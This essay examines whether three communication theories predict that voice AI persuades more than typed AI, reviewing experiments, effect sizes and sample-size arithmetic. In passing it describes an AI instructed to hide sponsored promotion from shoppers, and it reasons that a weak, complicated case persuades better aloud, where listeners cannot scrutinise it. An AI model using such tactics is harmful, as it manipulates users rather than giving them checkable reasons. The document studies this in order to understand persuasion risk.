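# Media Richness, Synchronicity and Social Presence: Do They Predict When Spoken AI Persuades More Than Written AI?

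## What changes when an AI speaks instead of writing

Voice AI is conversational AI that replies in synthetic speech, usually to a person who is also speaking. A modality is the form a message takes, such as text, speech, or speech with a visible face. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Businesses also use voice AI on the phone. Yelp, for example, uses it to take restaurant bookings, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

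Most of what researchers know about AI and persuasion comes from typed chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) collected 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran experiments on 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In both projects the AI persuaded in writing. People often rely on three theories of communication media to argue that the same AI would change more minds if it spoke, but all three describe communication between people.

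### Voice AI in late 2026

The older way to build a talking AI is to chain three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. Engineers call this a cascade, and most deployed voice systems still worked this way in March 2026, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). Because only text passes between the stages, the language model never receives the user's emotion, intonation or speaking rate (*TASTE2*, 2026). It gets the same text whether the user says "fine" cheerfully or through gritted teeth.

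The newer approach uses a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, a network trained on text, images and audio together. GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person does. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such models keep details that transcription loses. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) report in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that Google's equivalent is also getting better at picking up pitch and pace. In principle, a persuader that can hear hesitation can respond to it.

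Voice systems also differ in whether they can listen while they talk. A turn-based system waits for the user to fall silent and then replies, while a full-duplex system listens and speaks at once. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can say "mhmm" while the user is talking. Claude's voice mode was still turn-based that month, Anthropic told Engadget (*Claude's voice mode just got smarter*). A system that processes audio in one model can still take turns, as ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode did, and *DuplexCascade* presents a cascade that is full-duplex. The "voice AI" in a 2024 experiment may therefore be rather different from the products people use now, and a weak result for a slow, stilted cascade is poor evidence about GPT-Live.

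The words can change along with the sound. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model in the background and speaks the answer that comes back. OpenAI's sample code for developers instructs the background model to reply in two short spoken sentences. Developers would not normally give a typed chatbot that instruction. The underlying model can differ too. Engadget reported that until the July update, Anthropic sent voice queries to Haiku, its smallest model, to keep delays short. Anyone who compared typed and spoken Claude before then could easily have been comparing a large model with a small one.

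### Speaking to an AI and hearing it speak

Moving from text to voice usually changes both the AI's output and the user's input, but either can change without the other. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* describes two features of the same app. In voice mode, both sides speak. In dictation, the user speaks, the words appear as editable text in the message box, and Claude answers in writing. A developer could also build the reverse, where the user types and the AI answers aloud.

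The usual arguments for the power of voice concern how the AI sounds to the listener, such as warm, close or confident. But when users speak too, they cannot revise a sentence before it is heard, and they tend to say more than they would by typing. If a spoken conversation shifts opinions more than a written one, the cause could be what people heard or what they said. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the AI's voice by having all participants type and varying only whether the AI replies in speech or text.

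Five recent studies compare text with voice, though only some of them measure persuasion. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) let 92 people talk with an AI version of themselves thirty years older. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether AI characters could steer 576 people towards products with greener packaging. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) concerns survey interviews that an AI conducts. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI opponent.

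| Study | Written version | Spoken version | What changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | Typed chat with a still portrait | Dialogue in a clone of the user's own voice, with a still or an animated portrait | Input and output; with the animated portrait, also the face |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Typed chat, no face | Spoken dialogue with a visible avatar | Input, output and face |
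| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | ChatGPT by text only | ChatGPT by voice only, in a neutral or an expressive voice | Input and output |
| *AI Conversational Interviewing* | Typed interview | Spoken interview | Input and output; one further group chose its own channel |
| Jain and Wang | Typed debate | Spoken debate | Input and output |

All of these designs change how the user communicates as well as how the AI does. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn came close to a clean comparison in other respects. Their text chatbot and plain human avatar had similarly ordinary personas, parallel instructions and the same block of facts about packaging. But the avatar added a face, a synthetic voice and spoken input, and they acknowledge that their comparison does not separate these. If people choose the refill pouch more often after talking to the avatar, any of the three could be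 responsible.

Spoken conversations can also come with a transcript. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's servers divide the continuous audio into messages and display them in the app, which can also show cards with weather or share prices while the voice talks. A person looking at that screen can reread an argument as well as listen to it. Albrecht and colleagues count this chance to review messages among the advantages of their written version. A listener on the telephone must rely on memory. Experiments that show the transcript and experiments that hide it could therefore produce different results for "voice", even with the same model and script.

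### Persuasion and how to measure it

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what people think or do by communicating with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines it more narrowly as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. This distinction works well for written arguments but is harder to apply to a voice, because a warm tone is not a reason that anyone can check, and it need not deceive anyone.

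Experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, which includes manipulation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested an AI that promoted certain products to shoppers. Some shoppers saw a "Sponsored" label and knew about the promotion, while for others the AI was instructed to conceal its intent. Labeled promotion is open persuasion and concealed promotion comes close to manipulation, but the study measured both by the share of people who picked a sponsored product. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the AI said and what the shoppers knew.

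The persuasive effect of a conversation is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who had it and a control group who did not. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a proposed charge for driving into a city centre, from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Chance puts 500 of them in a typed conversation with an AI that argues for the charge, and 500 in a control group that watches a film about something else. Both groups average 45 beforehand. Afterwards the AI group averages 58 and the control group 48. The persuasive effect is

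58 − 48 = 10 points.

The persuasive effect is 10 points, which is the AI group's 13-point rise minus the 3 points the control group moved without hearing any argument. That size is realistic. Simon reports a similar average from a British study in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with AI.

If another 500 people hear the same case from a voice AI and end at an average of 60, the spoken conversation has an effect of 12 points, 2 more than text. The theories have to explain that 2-point difference, which is much harder to measure than the effect of the whole conversation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 500 has a standard error of 25 × √(2/500), or about 1.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That margin is small enough to detect the 10-point effect of text but too large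 to distinguish the 2-point difference from zero.

An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would reduce that to about 900 per group if ratings before and after correlate at 0.8. Albrecht and colleagues had 23 per group. On this scale, a study of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points between text and voice, even with the adjustment, which is more than the whole effect of the typed conversation. A finding of no significant difference between modalities can therefore be very weak evidence that they persuade equally well.

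Some researchers count supporters instead of averaging ratings. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then scored any support for a policy as 1 and everything else as 0. An effect of 0.20 on that measure means support rose by 20 percentage points (pp). Points on an attitude scale do not convert to percentage points, because a conversation that moves many people from just below the midpoint to just above it will add many supporters but barely change the average.

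### Three theories and a standard for judging them

Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed media richness theory in the 1980s for managers choosing between meetings, telephone calls and memos. They ranked media by how well they can change people's understanding, and argued that rich media suit matters that people could interpret in conflicting ways, while lean media are enough when people only lack information.

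Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich proposed media synchronicity theory in 1999 as an alternative to ranking media by richness. They argued that passing on new information goes better when people can take their time and reread, but reaching a shared understanding of it goes better when people work together at the same time.

Social presence theory comes from a 1976 book on telecommunications by John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie. They argued that media differ in how strongly they convey the sense of being with another person, and that this difference matters most when the relationship between the people is important, as in a dispute or a negotiation.

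Theories of media richness, synchronicity and social presence were about communication between people, and persuasion was not their main subject. Anyone who uses them to predict that spoken AI will persuade more than written AI has to add an assumption, for example that better understanding leads to agreement. That assumption can fail, because a listener who understands a weak argument better may be quicker to reject it.

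A simple contest between text and voice is also a poor test. Voice might win because people stayed in the conversation longer, which would be no credit to social presence theory. Or it might tie with text because listeners felt closer to the AI but could not reread its arguments, in which case the theory could be right about presence even though the totals came out equal. A theory passes only if all of the following hold:

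1. The channel changes the intermediate state in the theory, such as shared understanding or the sense of another's presence.
2. That state changes persuasion.
3. The conditions in the theory decide when this happens.

The first two requirements combine by multiplication. Suppose speech raises people's sense of presence by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of presence moves attitudes by 1.5 points. Presence then accounts for 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points of the 2-point advantage in the example above, and something else produced the remaining 0.8. If either effect is zero, presence explains none of the advantage. For example, speech might make people feel accompanied without changing their opinions at all. Social presence theory would then correctly describe the experience of voice AI but would not help predict its influence.

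The 1.5, the effect of social presence on attitudes, is much harder to estimate. Researchers can randomly assign people to text or voice, but they can't assign how present the AI feels, so they usually measure presence after the conversation and correlate it with attitude change. People who came to agree with the AI may rate it as more present because they agreed. A better experiment would keep the channel and the arguments the same and vary something else that changes presence.

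Media richness theory implies that the advantage of voice over text should grow as a question becomes more open to conflicting interpretations, and should shrink or vanish when people only need a fact. If the advantage were the same for both kinds of question, richness would be a poor explanation for it.

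## Media richness: more cues for ambiguous matters

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". People who see a matter differently can reach an understanding quickly through a rich medium, but through a lean medium they take a long time or never reach one.

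### Four criteria and a ranking

Daft and Lengel judged a medium by how fast the other person can respond, how many cues it carries, how personal it is and how varied its language is. Fast feedback lets a speaker notice and correct a misunderstanding. Cues such as tone of voice and facial expression add to the meaning of the words. Varied language helps because ordinary sentences can express more kinds of ideas than numbers can.

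An earlier report, *Information Richness* (Daft and Lengel, 1983), ranked five media, which the table lists from richest to leanest. The last two rows apply the same criteria to AI.

| Medium | Feedback | Cues besides the words | Personal | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Immediate | Voice, face and body | Yes | Natural |
| Telephone | Fast | Voice | Yes | Natural |
| Letter or memo | Slow | Very few | Yes | Natural |
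| Bulletin or formal document | Slow | Very few | No | Natural |
| Statistical report | None | None | No | Numbers |
| Typed AI chat | Fast | Very few | Yes | Natural |
| Voice AI | Fast | Voice | Yes | Natural |

The right medium depends on whether people face uncertainty or equivocality. Uncertainty is a lack of information. Daft and Lengel compared it to twenty questions, a game in which the player knows what to ask and every answer narrows the possibilities. Equivocality means that people can interpret a situation in several conflicting ways, so more facts may not help. It resembles a game with contradictory rules, or one that the players have to invent. Managers who want to know why clerical staff are leaving can run a survey. But they can't use a survey to decide whether to buy another company, so they have to talk until they agree on what problem the purchase would solve.

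That is why Daft and Lengel matched rich media to equivocal matters. Uncertainty calls for more information, which written reports can supply. Rich media can even get in the way, because a facial expression may distract from a routine message.

In one of their examples, a business-school dean had to pick ten professors for extra raises. He asked department heads to summarise each candidate's record on a page, then score everyone out of ten. Several professors complained that the best work had gone unrewarded. The next year the dean and the heads spent a whole day arguing over the records, and the faculty accepted the result. The example illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence for it, since spending longer on the decision may also have improved it.

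### Two questions for an AI adviser

Consider again the proposed charge for driving into a city centre. A resident drives in three days a week, 46 weeks a year, and asks an AI adviser whether she should switch to the bus. The charge would be £9 a day and an annual bus pass costs £1,020. Driving would therefore cost her

3 × 46 × £9 = £1,242 a year,

which is £222 more than the pass, before fuel and parking. She knew what to ask and lacked only a number, so this is uncertainty. If the AI is trying to get her onto the bus, the £222 is its argument, and media richness theory gives no reason to expect that figure to work better aloud.

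Then she asks whether the charge is fair. It might be, because drivers pay for the congestion they cause, but it might not be, because a cleaner pays the same as a lawyer or because her suburb has no trains. She can't decide which of these matters most by looking at more figures, so the question is equivocal. After the AI's first argument she says, slowly and without much conviction, "I suppose drivers should pay something." An AI that processes sound directly could detect the hesitation and ask who she thinks should be exempt. A typed chatbot or a cascade would receive only the words, and could easily mistake them for agreement and move on.

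The theory predicts that voice will have an advantage in this second conversation. Both the typed and the spoken AI can reply immediately, address her personally and use ordinary language, so the advantage has to come from the extra cues in speech.

### From managers' choices to persuasion

People who apply the theory to AI sometimes leave out the condition about equivocality. Sprenkamp, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective EU E-Participation*, used it to justify a chatbot for exploring public comments on European Union proposals. They took the theory to mean that a medium is more effective the more interactive it is. Daft and Lengel's claim was narrower, and it concerned understanding among colleagues. Getting from there to "voice AI persuades more than typed AI on ambiguous issues" takes four more premises:

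- Talking to an AI is a richer form of communication than typing to it.
- Using a richer medium improves people's understanding of ambiguous matters, beyond being the medium that managers prefer.
- Better understanding brings the listener closer to the AI's position.
- The issue is equivocal for the person who is listening.

Whether an issue is equivocal depends on the person as well as the topic. Someone who has campaigned against the driving charge for years has a settled view of what it means, while a neighbour who heard about it yesterday may not. Researchers who label topics "factual" or "ambiguous" without asking participants could therefore miss the effect they are looking for.

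The step from understanding to agreement is less certain. In Daft and Lengel's theory, managers resolve an equivocal matter by exchanging opinions, and they may settle on an interpretation that none of them started with. An AI instructed to argue for the driving charge isn't trying to reach a joint interpretation, so this part of the theory may not apply.

Older research on communication between people also fits badly with the idea that richer media persuade more. Kinney and Watson (1992), in *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication*, cite three studies that found more opinion change after audio conversations than after face-to-face ones, even though face-to-face conversation is richer. They also cite evidence that some messages persuade better in writing than in speech.

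### How much richer is voice than typed chat?

A telephone call differs from a memo in both feedback and cues, but a voice AI differs from a typed one mainly in cues. The gap in richness between the two kinds of AI is therefore probably smaller than the 1980s ranking of speech above writing suggests. Kinney and Watson describe a later version of the ranking that puts live text messages just below the telephone and above ordinary email.

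People's experience complicates the ranking further. John Carlson and Robert Zmud proposed channel expansion theory in the 1990s, after tests of media richness theory had produced confusing results for email. They argued that a medium seems richer to people who have more experience with it, the topic, their organisation and the person they are communicating with. Someone who has emailed a colleague for years may read irritation into a missing greeting that a newcomer wouldn't notice. Researchers had tested the theory in only two studies, both of email, before *Perceptions of Organizational Media Richness* (Timmerman and Madhavapeddi, 2008) extended the tests to other electronic and traditional media.

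If channel expansion theory holds for AI, voice should have its smallest advantage among people who have typed to chatbots for years and rarely speak to them. The advantage might grow as they get used to talking. An experimenter could check this by recording how much each participant has used both modes before the study. But even users who have learned to type "honestly, I'm not sure" can't give a typed sentence a hesitant tone without changing its words.

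In *The Psychobiological Model* (2004), Ned Kock gave richness an evolutionary explanation that became media naturalness theory. He argued that humans evolved to communicate face to face, so a medium that removes parts of that experience demands more mental effort and leaves more room for misinterpretation. In his theory, speech contributes more to a medium's naturalness than facial expressions or body language do. This suggests that switching an AI from text to voice should make a bigger difference than adding a visible face to the voice, which researchers could test.

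The voice would not necessarily persuade more. Media naturalness theory makes predictions about effort, ambiguity and physiological arousal, but not about how well a task turns out. Kock also expected people to adapt to the medium. In one comparison on complex tasks, people using instant messaging reported about 40% more mental effort and 80% more ambiguity than people working face to face, but the quality of their work was no lower. Less effort could help or hinder persuasion, because a relaxed listener may follow a good argument more easily or may have more attention left to find its flaws.

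### Do richer media improve results?

Much of the early support for media richness theory came from asking managers which medium they would choose. Daft and Lengel cite their own finding that managers preferred face-to-face communication for equivocal messages and written media for clear ones. This finding shows what managers believe about media or are used to, but not that they would have understood each other less well by memo. In *Rethinking Media Richness*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) describe the theory as claiming that people perform better when the medium suits the task. Testing that claim requires assigning people to a medium and measuring how well they perform.

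Kinney and Watson randomly paired 234 students, who communicated face to face, by telephone or through live text messages on a split screen. Each pair worked on eight mathematical and verbal problems with correct answers, and also divided charitable funds among six projects, a task with no correct answer. Everyone gave their own answers before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure how far the partners had moved towards agreement. This is the closest of their measures to persuasion.

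Pairs using text took about 25 minutes per task, compared with about 10 by telephone and 9 in person. The medium did not significantly affect agreement or satisfaction with the communication. On the funding task, where richness should have helped most, the agreement score rose by 0.5 for pairs who met in person and by 0.4 for pairs using the telephone or text. Text pairs also took longer on the problems with correct answers (28.5 minutes, against 11.6 by telephone), although the theory suggests that text would save time on these.

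The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 39 pairs per medium and a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in agreement scores, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more between two media on a single task. Students also found the problems with correct answers harder, so the tasks differed in difficulty as well as equivocality. Kinney and Watson acknowledge that the partners in each pair were strangers who met briefly, and suggest that people who cannot choose their medium may work harder to overcome its limits.

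In *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, Dennis and Kinney (1998) again used two-person teams, but varied the number of cues and the speed of feedback, comparing computer messages with video. People noticed both differences in richness, but using the richer medium for the more equivocal task did not improve decisions, speed them up, bring partners closer together or leave them more satisfied. Teams with fewer cues were slower, but the delay was larger on the less equivocal task, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

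This result is more damaging to the theory than finding no effect of the medium would have been. The manipulation evidently worked, since people perceived the richness and the medium affected their speed. But the results did not support the predicted match between richness and equivocality, which is the part of the theory needed to predict when voice should outperform text.

Evidence from workplaces is slightly more favourable to media richness theory. *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness* covered online databases, email, voicemail and videoconferencing in several organisations. The results varied with the dataset and the method of analysis but gave modest support to the idea that a medium's usefulness depends on the task. Field data like these come from real work with real colleagues, but they make it harder to separate the effects of the medium from people's reasons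 for using it.

The clearest result in Kinney and Watson's experiment was that speaking saved time, but this may not carry over to AI in the same form. In their text conversations both partners had to type, whereas with an AI only the user types, and the AI can produce a long reply in seconds.

### Political video compared with text

Experiments on political video address persuasion more directly, because they measure whether people changed their minds. Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published two of them in 2021, with 7,609 American participants in total. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, the first used 48 political advertisements and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of several messages, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received no information. They then said whether the message was believable,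 whether they agreed with it, how much the subject mattered to them and whether they wanted to know more.

People were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but video's advantage was only a third as large for attitudes and behaviour. Wittenberg's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, reports a similar pattern across a larger body of work that included eight experiments, more than 20,000 adults and over 150 messages. Videos were substantially more believable than their transcripts but changed attitudes only marginally more. In a study that contacted people again several days later, both formats still had a persuasive effect.

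"Marginally" may be misleading, though, because MIT News also reports that the gap between reading the transcript and watching the video was as great as the gap between receiving nothing and reading the transcript. If the transcript moved opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale, the video would have moved it by about 2, which is a small advantage in points but twice the effect.

A typed political conversation with an AI can already move people by about 10 points, as in the British study that Simon described. Speech would bring the total to about 11 if its extra cues add about a point to whatever the words achieve, but the total could be far higher if they multiply the effect of the words. We can't tell from experiments with short clips which would happen in a long conversation.

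Research on health messages doesn't settle the matter either. In a Dutch trial of an online obesity-prevention programme, *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, the video version significantly lowered both body mass index and energy intake relative to a control group, while the text version significantly lowered only energy intake. But each version was compared with the control group, and a significant result for one and not the other doesn't establish a difference between them. A review, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. It suggests that readers may do more mental work because they have to imagine what they read.

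Wittenberg and her colleagues' design is useful for assessing media richness theory because it comes close to isolating cues. The video and its transcript use the same words, and neither can answer a question or address the viewer by name. Video adds voices, faces and pictures, but it changed attitudes only slightly more than the transcript did. Cues are also the main difference between voice AI and typed AI, so this result is a reason to expect a modest advantage for voice.

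The experiments provide less evidence on whether that advantage depends on equivocality. In the Covid-19 study, effects differed little between political and non-political messages. If political messages are more open to interpretation, media richness theory would predict a larger benefit from video for them. But the political/non-political split is a rough proxy for equivocality, since a political clip can make a simple factual claim and a clip about vaccines can leave a viewer unsure what to think.

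Recorded video also differs from an AI conversation in ways that could make it a poor guide. Footage can show an event, which probably explains some of its believability, whereas an AI that only speaks can only describe it. Participants in the experiments received each message whether or not it interested them, but Rand pointed out that on a real newsfeed, video might attract more attention than text and so reach more people. Wittenberg found that political videos tended to attract more interest on Facebook than text-based news articles, but people showed no consistent preference for video when she let them choose in a controlled experiment.

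The biggest difference is that a video can't respond, so an advertisement stays the same however doubtful the viewer sounds. In the conversation about the driving charge, the extra cue was the resident's hesitation, and it was useful only because the AI could hear it and change its next question.

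## Media synchronicity: timing, rereading and shared focus

Hearing a listener hesitate helps an AI only if it responds before the conversation moves on. Media synchronicity theory deals with this kind of timing. Dennis and Valacich developed it partly in response to the poor results of media richness theory. They argued that the earlier theory was wrong to look for one best medium for a whole task, because every task involves two kinds of communication and a medium that helps with one can hinder the other.

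### Conveyance and convergence

Conveyance is passing on new information that the receiver then thinks over alone. Convergence is comparing interpretations until people agree on what the information means, or accept that they can't agree. Suppose a council officer conveys a 40-page traffic forecast for the driving charge by emailing it to two councillors. Each reads it at home, goes back to the table of journey times and forms a view. Convergence begins when they meet the next morning and discover that one would call a 12% fall in traffic a success, while the other was hoping for 30%. They talk until they settle on a target of 20%.

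New information takes time to digest. Dennis and Valacich warned that people who have to respond immediately tend to fall back on habits and stereotypes. Convergence usually takes less effort because each councillor has already reduced the 40 pages to a few conclusions. Quick replies help at that stage.

Synchronicity means working together at the same time with a shared focus. Media synchronicity theory predicts that low-synchronicity media, such as email, are better for conveyance, and that high-synchronicity media, such as meetings and telephone calls, are better for convergence. Dennis, Fuller and Valacich (2008) kept this prediction when they expanded the theory in *Media, tasks, and communication processes*. They expected people to do better with several media than with one because most tasks involve both processes.

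Media synchronicity theory differs most clearly from media richness theory on equivocal questions. Daft and Lengel would have sent the councillors straight to a meeting, but Dennis and Valacich would have had them read the forecast first, because a group without enough information can converge on the wrong answer.

### Five capabilities of a medium

In the 2008 version, a medium's synchronicity depends on five capabilities. Torro, Pirkkalainen and Li (2022) summarise the direction of each in *Media synchronicity in organizational social exchange*:

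- Transmission velocity is how fast a medium delivers a message. It raises synchronicity, because people can respond to each other quickly.
- Symbol sets are the ways in which people can express meaning through the medium, such as written words, tables, tone of voice or gestures. Natural ones, which people see or hear, raise synchronicity, while typed or written ones lower it.
- Parallelism is how many transmissions can usefully take place at once. It lowers synchronicity: in a busy group chat with four conversations going on, people attend to different things.
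- Rehearsability is how far the sender can revise a message before sending it. It lowers synchronicity, because the other person has to wait.
- Reprocessability is how far the receiver can go back over a message. It lowers synchronicity too, since one person may be rereading an earlier point after the other has moved on.

In the 1999 version, Dennis and Valacich used "immediacy of feedback" instead of transmission velocity and thought that the variety of symbols mattered only when people lacked a symbol they needed. On that view, a voice AI's tone helps only in conversations that depend on tone of voice, whereas on the later view, speech makes any conversation more synchronous.

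Familiarity also affects how much synchronicity people need. An established team has agreed roles and shared memories, so a short message like "same problem as the bus lanes" can replace a long discussion. Dennis and Valacich therefore expected established groups to need less convergence than new ones, and to depend less on highly synchronous media. If the same holds for AI, voice should have its largest advantage in a first conversation and a smaller one after months of use. But familiarity with an AI can be one-sided. A user may feel she knows the system well when it has no record of her, or it may have stored details about her commute from a conversation she has forgotten.

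### Scoring typed and spoken AI

Dennis and Valacich rated nine media on the 1999 capabilities. They scored the telephone low for both rehearsability and reprocessability, and typed chat between people low to medium for both. Typed AI chat should score higher on both, because the user can edit her message without keeping anyone waiting, and the whole conversation stays on the screen. The scores below are judgements based on the 2008 definitions, not measurements.

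| Capability | Typed AI chat | Voice AI | Voice AI with a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission velocity (raises synchronicity) | Medium to high: replies start within seconds, but the user has to type | High: each side hears the other almost immediately | High, for the same reason |
| Symbol sets (natural ones raise synchronicity) | Low in natural symbols: written words, tables and links, but no tone | Medium: spoken words and tone, but no face or gestures | Medium: speech, plus writing |
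| Parallelism (lowers synchronicity) | Low: one conversation, though a message can cover several points | Low: one conversation, usually one point at a time | Low, for the same reason |
| Rehearsability (lowers synchronicity) | High: both sides can finish a message before sending it | Low for the user; medium for the AI, which can draft a reply but can't stay silent for long | Same as voice AI |
| Reprocessability (lowers synchronicity) | High: the user can scroll back | Low: the user has to remember, or ask again | Medium to high: it depends on whether the user looks at the screen |
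| Overall synchronicity | Medium | High | Medium to high |

Parallelism makes little difference here. George, Carlson and Valacich left it out of their analysis in *Media Selection as a Strategic Component of Communication* because they were studying one sender and one receiver, which is also the usual situation with an AI. Full-duplex voice systems let both sides make a sound at once, but so does the telephone, which Dennis and Valacich rated low on parallelism because a line carries only one useful conversation. When an AI says "mhmm" while the user is talking, it is giving faster feedback, not starting a second conversation.

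Asking a voice AI to repeat itself isn't quite the same as rereading, because the AI will probably rephrase its answer. The resident who asks to hear the bus figures again might hear a different emphasis or one figure fewer.

### Where AI departs from the theory's assumptions

People usually take longer to write a careful message. A colleague who spends twenty minutes polishing an email keeps the recipient waiting for twenty minutes, and Dennis and Valacich noted that greater rehearsability often comes with slower feedback. An AI can produce four well-organised paragraphs in seconds, so the user gets the benefits of rehearsal without the wait. A model that reasons at length first takes longer, but still far less time than a person would need to write the same text.

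Older media also rarely offered both fast feedback and easy rereading. In the 1999 ratings, every medium with high reprocessability was rated low or low to medium on feedback. Typed AI chat combines quick replies with a complete record, and voice AI with a transcript adds tone of voice. Neither fits neatly at one end of a scale from email to the telephone.

The length of replies also matters, because convergence works through short messages going quickly back and forth. If a chatbot answers "Is the charge fair?" with 400 words on congestion, exemptions and bus funding, the resident has to digest all of it before she can reply sensibly. The conversation then becomes mostly conveyance, even though the medium is fast enough for convergence. A two-sentence limit, like the one in OpenAI's sample code for voice, would change this. Comparing a long-winded typed chatbot with a brief spoken one would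 therefore confuse the effect of speech with the effect of short turns.

The delays are also one-sided. Either person can delay an email exchange, but in typed chat with an AI, nearly all the delay comes from the user. She can answer at once or spend an hour looking something up, and the AI will still reply within seconds, so she largely decides how synchronous the chat is. She has less control in speech, because a turn-based system treats a long enough silence as the end of her turn.

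### Persuading with evidence and working towards agreement

Persuading someone with new evidence resembles conveyance. Suppose the AI tells the resident about a traffic forecast, three exemption rules and the results of similar charges in two other cities. She has to absorb all this, compare the cities and perhaps return to the exemptions. Media synchronicity theory suggests she will do this better in text.

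Working towards agreement or a commitment resembles convergence. Suppose instead that she already knows the arguments and says she could accept the charge if night-shift nurses didn't have to pay. The AI asks whether an exemption from 8 p.m. would be enough. She says 7 p.m. would be better, and it asks whether she would write to the council supporting that version. Each reply depends on the one before, so speech should have the advantage.

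These predictions extend the theory, which concerns people who share a task rather than a persuader with its own aim. George and colleagues point out that the 2008 paper also explicitly excluded situations in which some participants intend to deceive others.

Robert and Dennis's *Paradox of Richness* (2005) addressed persuasion more directly, drawing on Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. In that model, people examine an argument closely only if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Robert and Dennis argued that live conversation raises motivation, because it is hard to ignore someone you have agreed to talk to, but reduces the ability to examine what is said, because the listener can't stop to reread or look something up.

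They expected this to matter most for complex messages. In their example, a chief executive hears a request in person to fund a highly technical project. She can't work through the details on the spot, so she turns it down, puts off the decision or trusts the head of technology who is asking. If the request is written and she is motivated enough to read it, she can examine it properly. Simple messages don't have this problem, so live conversation may be the better choice for them.

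This suggests that text helps a persuader only if the evidence is good. Rereading a strong case should produce more agreement, and in the elaboration likelihood model such agreement also lasts longer. Rereading a weak case gives people time to think of objections and may make them disagree more. Robert and Dennis assumed that the sender wants the receiver's unbiased opinion. A persuader with a weak but complicated case might want a biased one, and would do better to present the case aloud, where listeners are more likely to judge it by how credible the speaker seems.

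The part of their argument about motivation may apply less to AI. An email can sit unread for a week, but someone who types a question to a chatbot has already chosen to converse and is probably watching the reply appear. The difference in attention between typed and spoken AI should therefore be smaller than the difference between email and a telephone call.

Research on deception also suggests that interaction helps, though not speech in particular. *Does participation affect deception success* (2001) argues that deceivers do better in a dialogue, where the receiver can ask questions and comment, than in an uninterrupted monologue. Typed and spoken AI both allow dialogue, so if dialogue is what helps a persuader, a chatbot that writes short messages could get much of the benefit without a voice.

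### Testing the predictions with AI

An experiment could cross the two kinds of conversation with the two modalities. Suppose the evidence is strong and the four groups show these persuasive effects, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Conversation | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 12 | 9 |
| Working towards agreement | 8 | 11 |

Text and voice both average 10 points, so a study that mixed the two kinds of conversation would find no difference between them. The theory would still be right, because text is 3 points ahead for evidence and voice is 3 points ahead for agreement. The pattern to test is the sum of those advantages:

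(12 − 9) + (11 − 8) = 6 points.

If the standard deviation is again 25 points, an experiment would need about 545 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If each advantage were only 1 point, the sum would be 2 points and the experiment would need about 4,900 people per group.

The experimenter should also measure how well each conversation achieved its purpose. After the evidence conversation, participants could answer questions about the forecast and the two cities. After the other conversation, they could write down what they had agreed to, and the experimenter could compare their accounts with the AI's summary. If voice produced more agreement but people in the two modalities understood the outcome equally well, something other than convergence would explain the difference in agreement.

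The theory also gives rise to some narrower predictions:

- A transcript should improve spoken persuasion by strong evidence, because it restores the chance to reread. It could weaken spoken persuasion towards agreement if people look back at earlier lines and lose track of the current one.
- Shorter replies should help typed AI more with agreement than with evidence.
- Reading the evidence first and then talking about it should persuade better than talking first and reading afterwards.
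- The advantage of voice in reaching agreement should shrink as people become familiar with both the topic and the AI.

The transcript test is probably the easiest to run well. Everyone hears the same voice and only half also see the transcript, so tone and speed don't differ between the groups.

### Tests among people

*Beyond media richness* (Dennis, Valacich and colleagues, 1998) reported the earliest experiment on media synchronicity theory, a year before the paper that first set out the theory at length. The laboratory study examined how different media affected conveyance and convergence, and found preliminary support for the theory. Dennis and Valacich were testing their own new theory, so the result needed independent replication.

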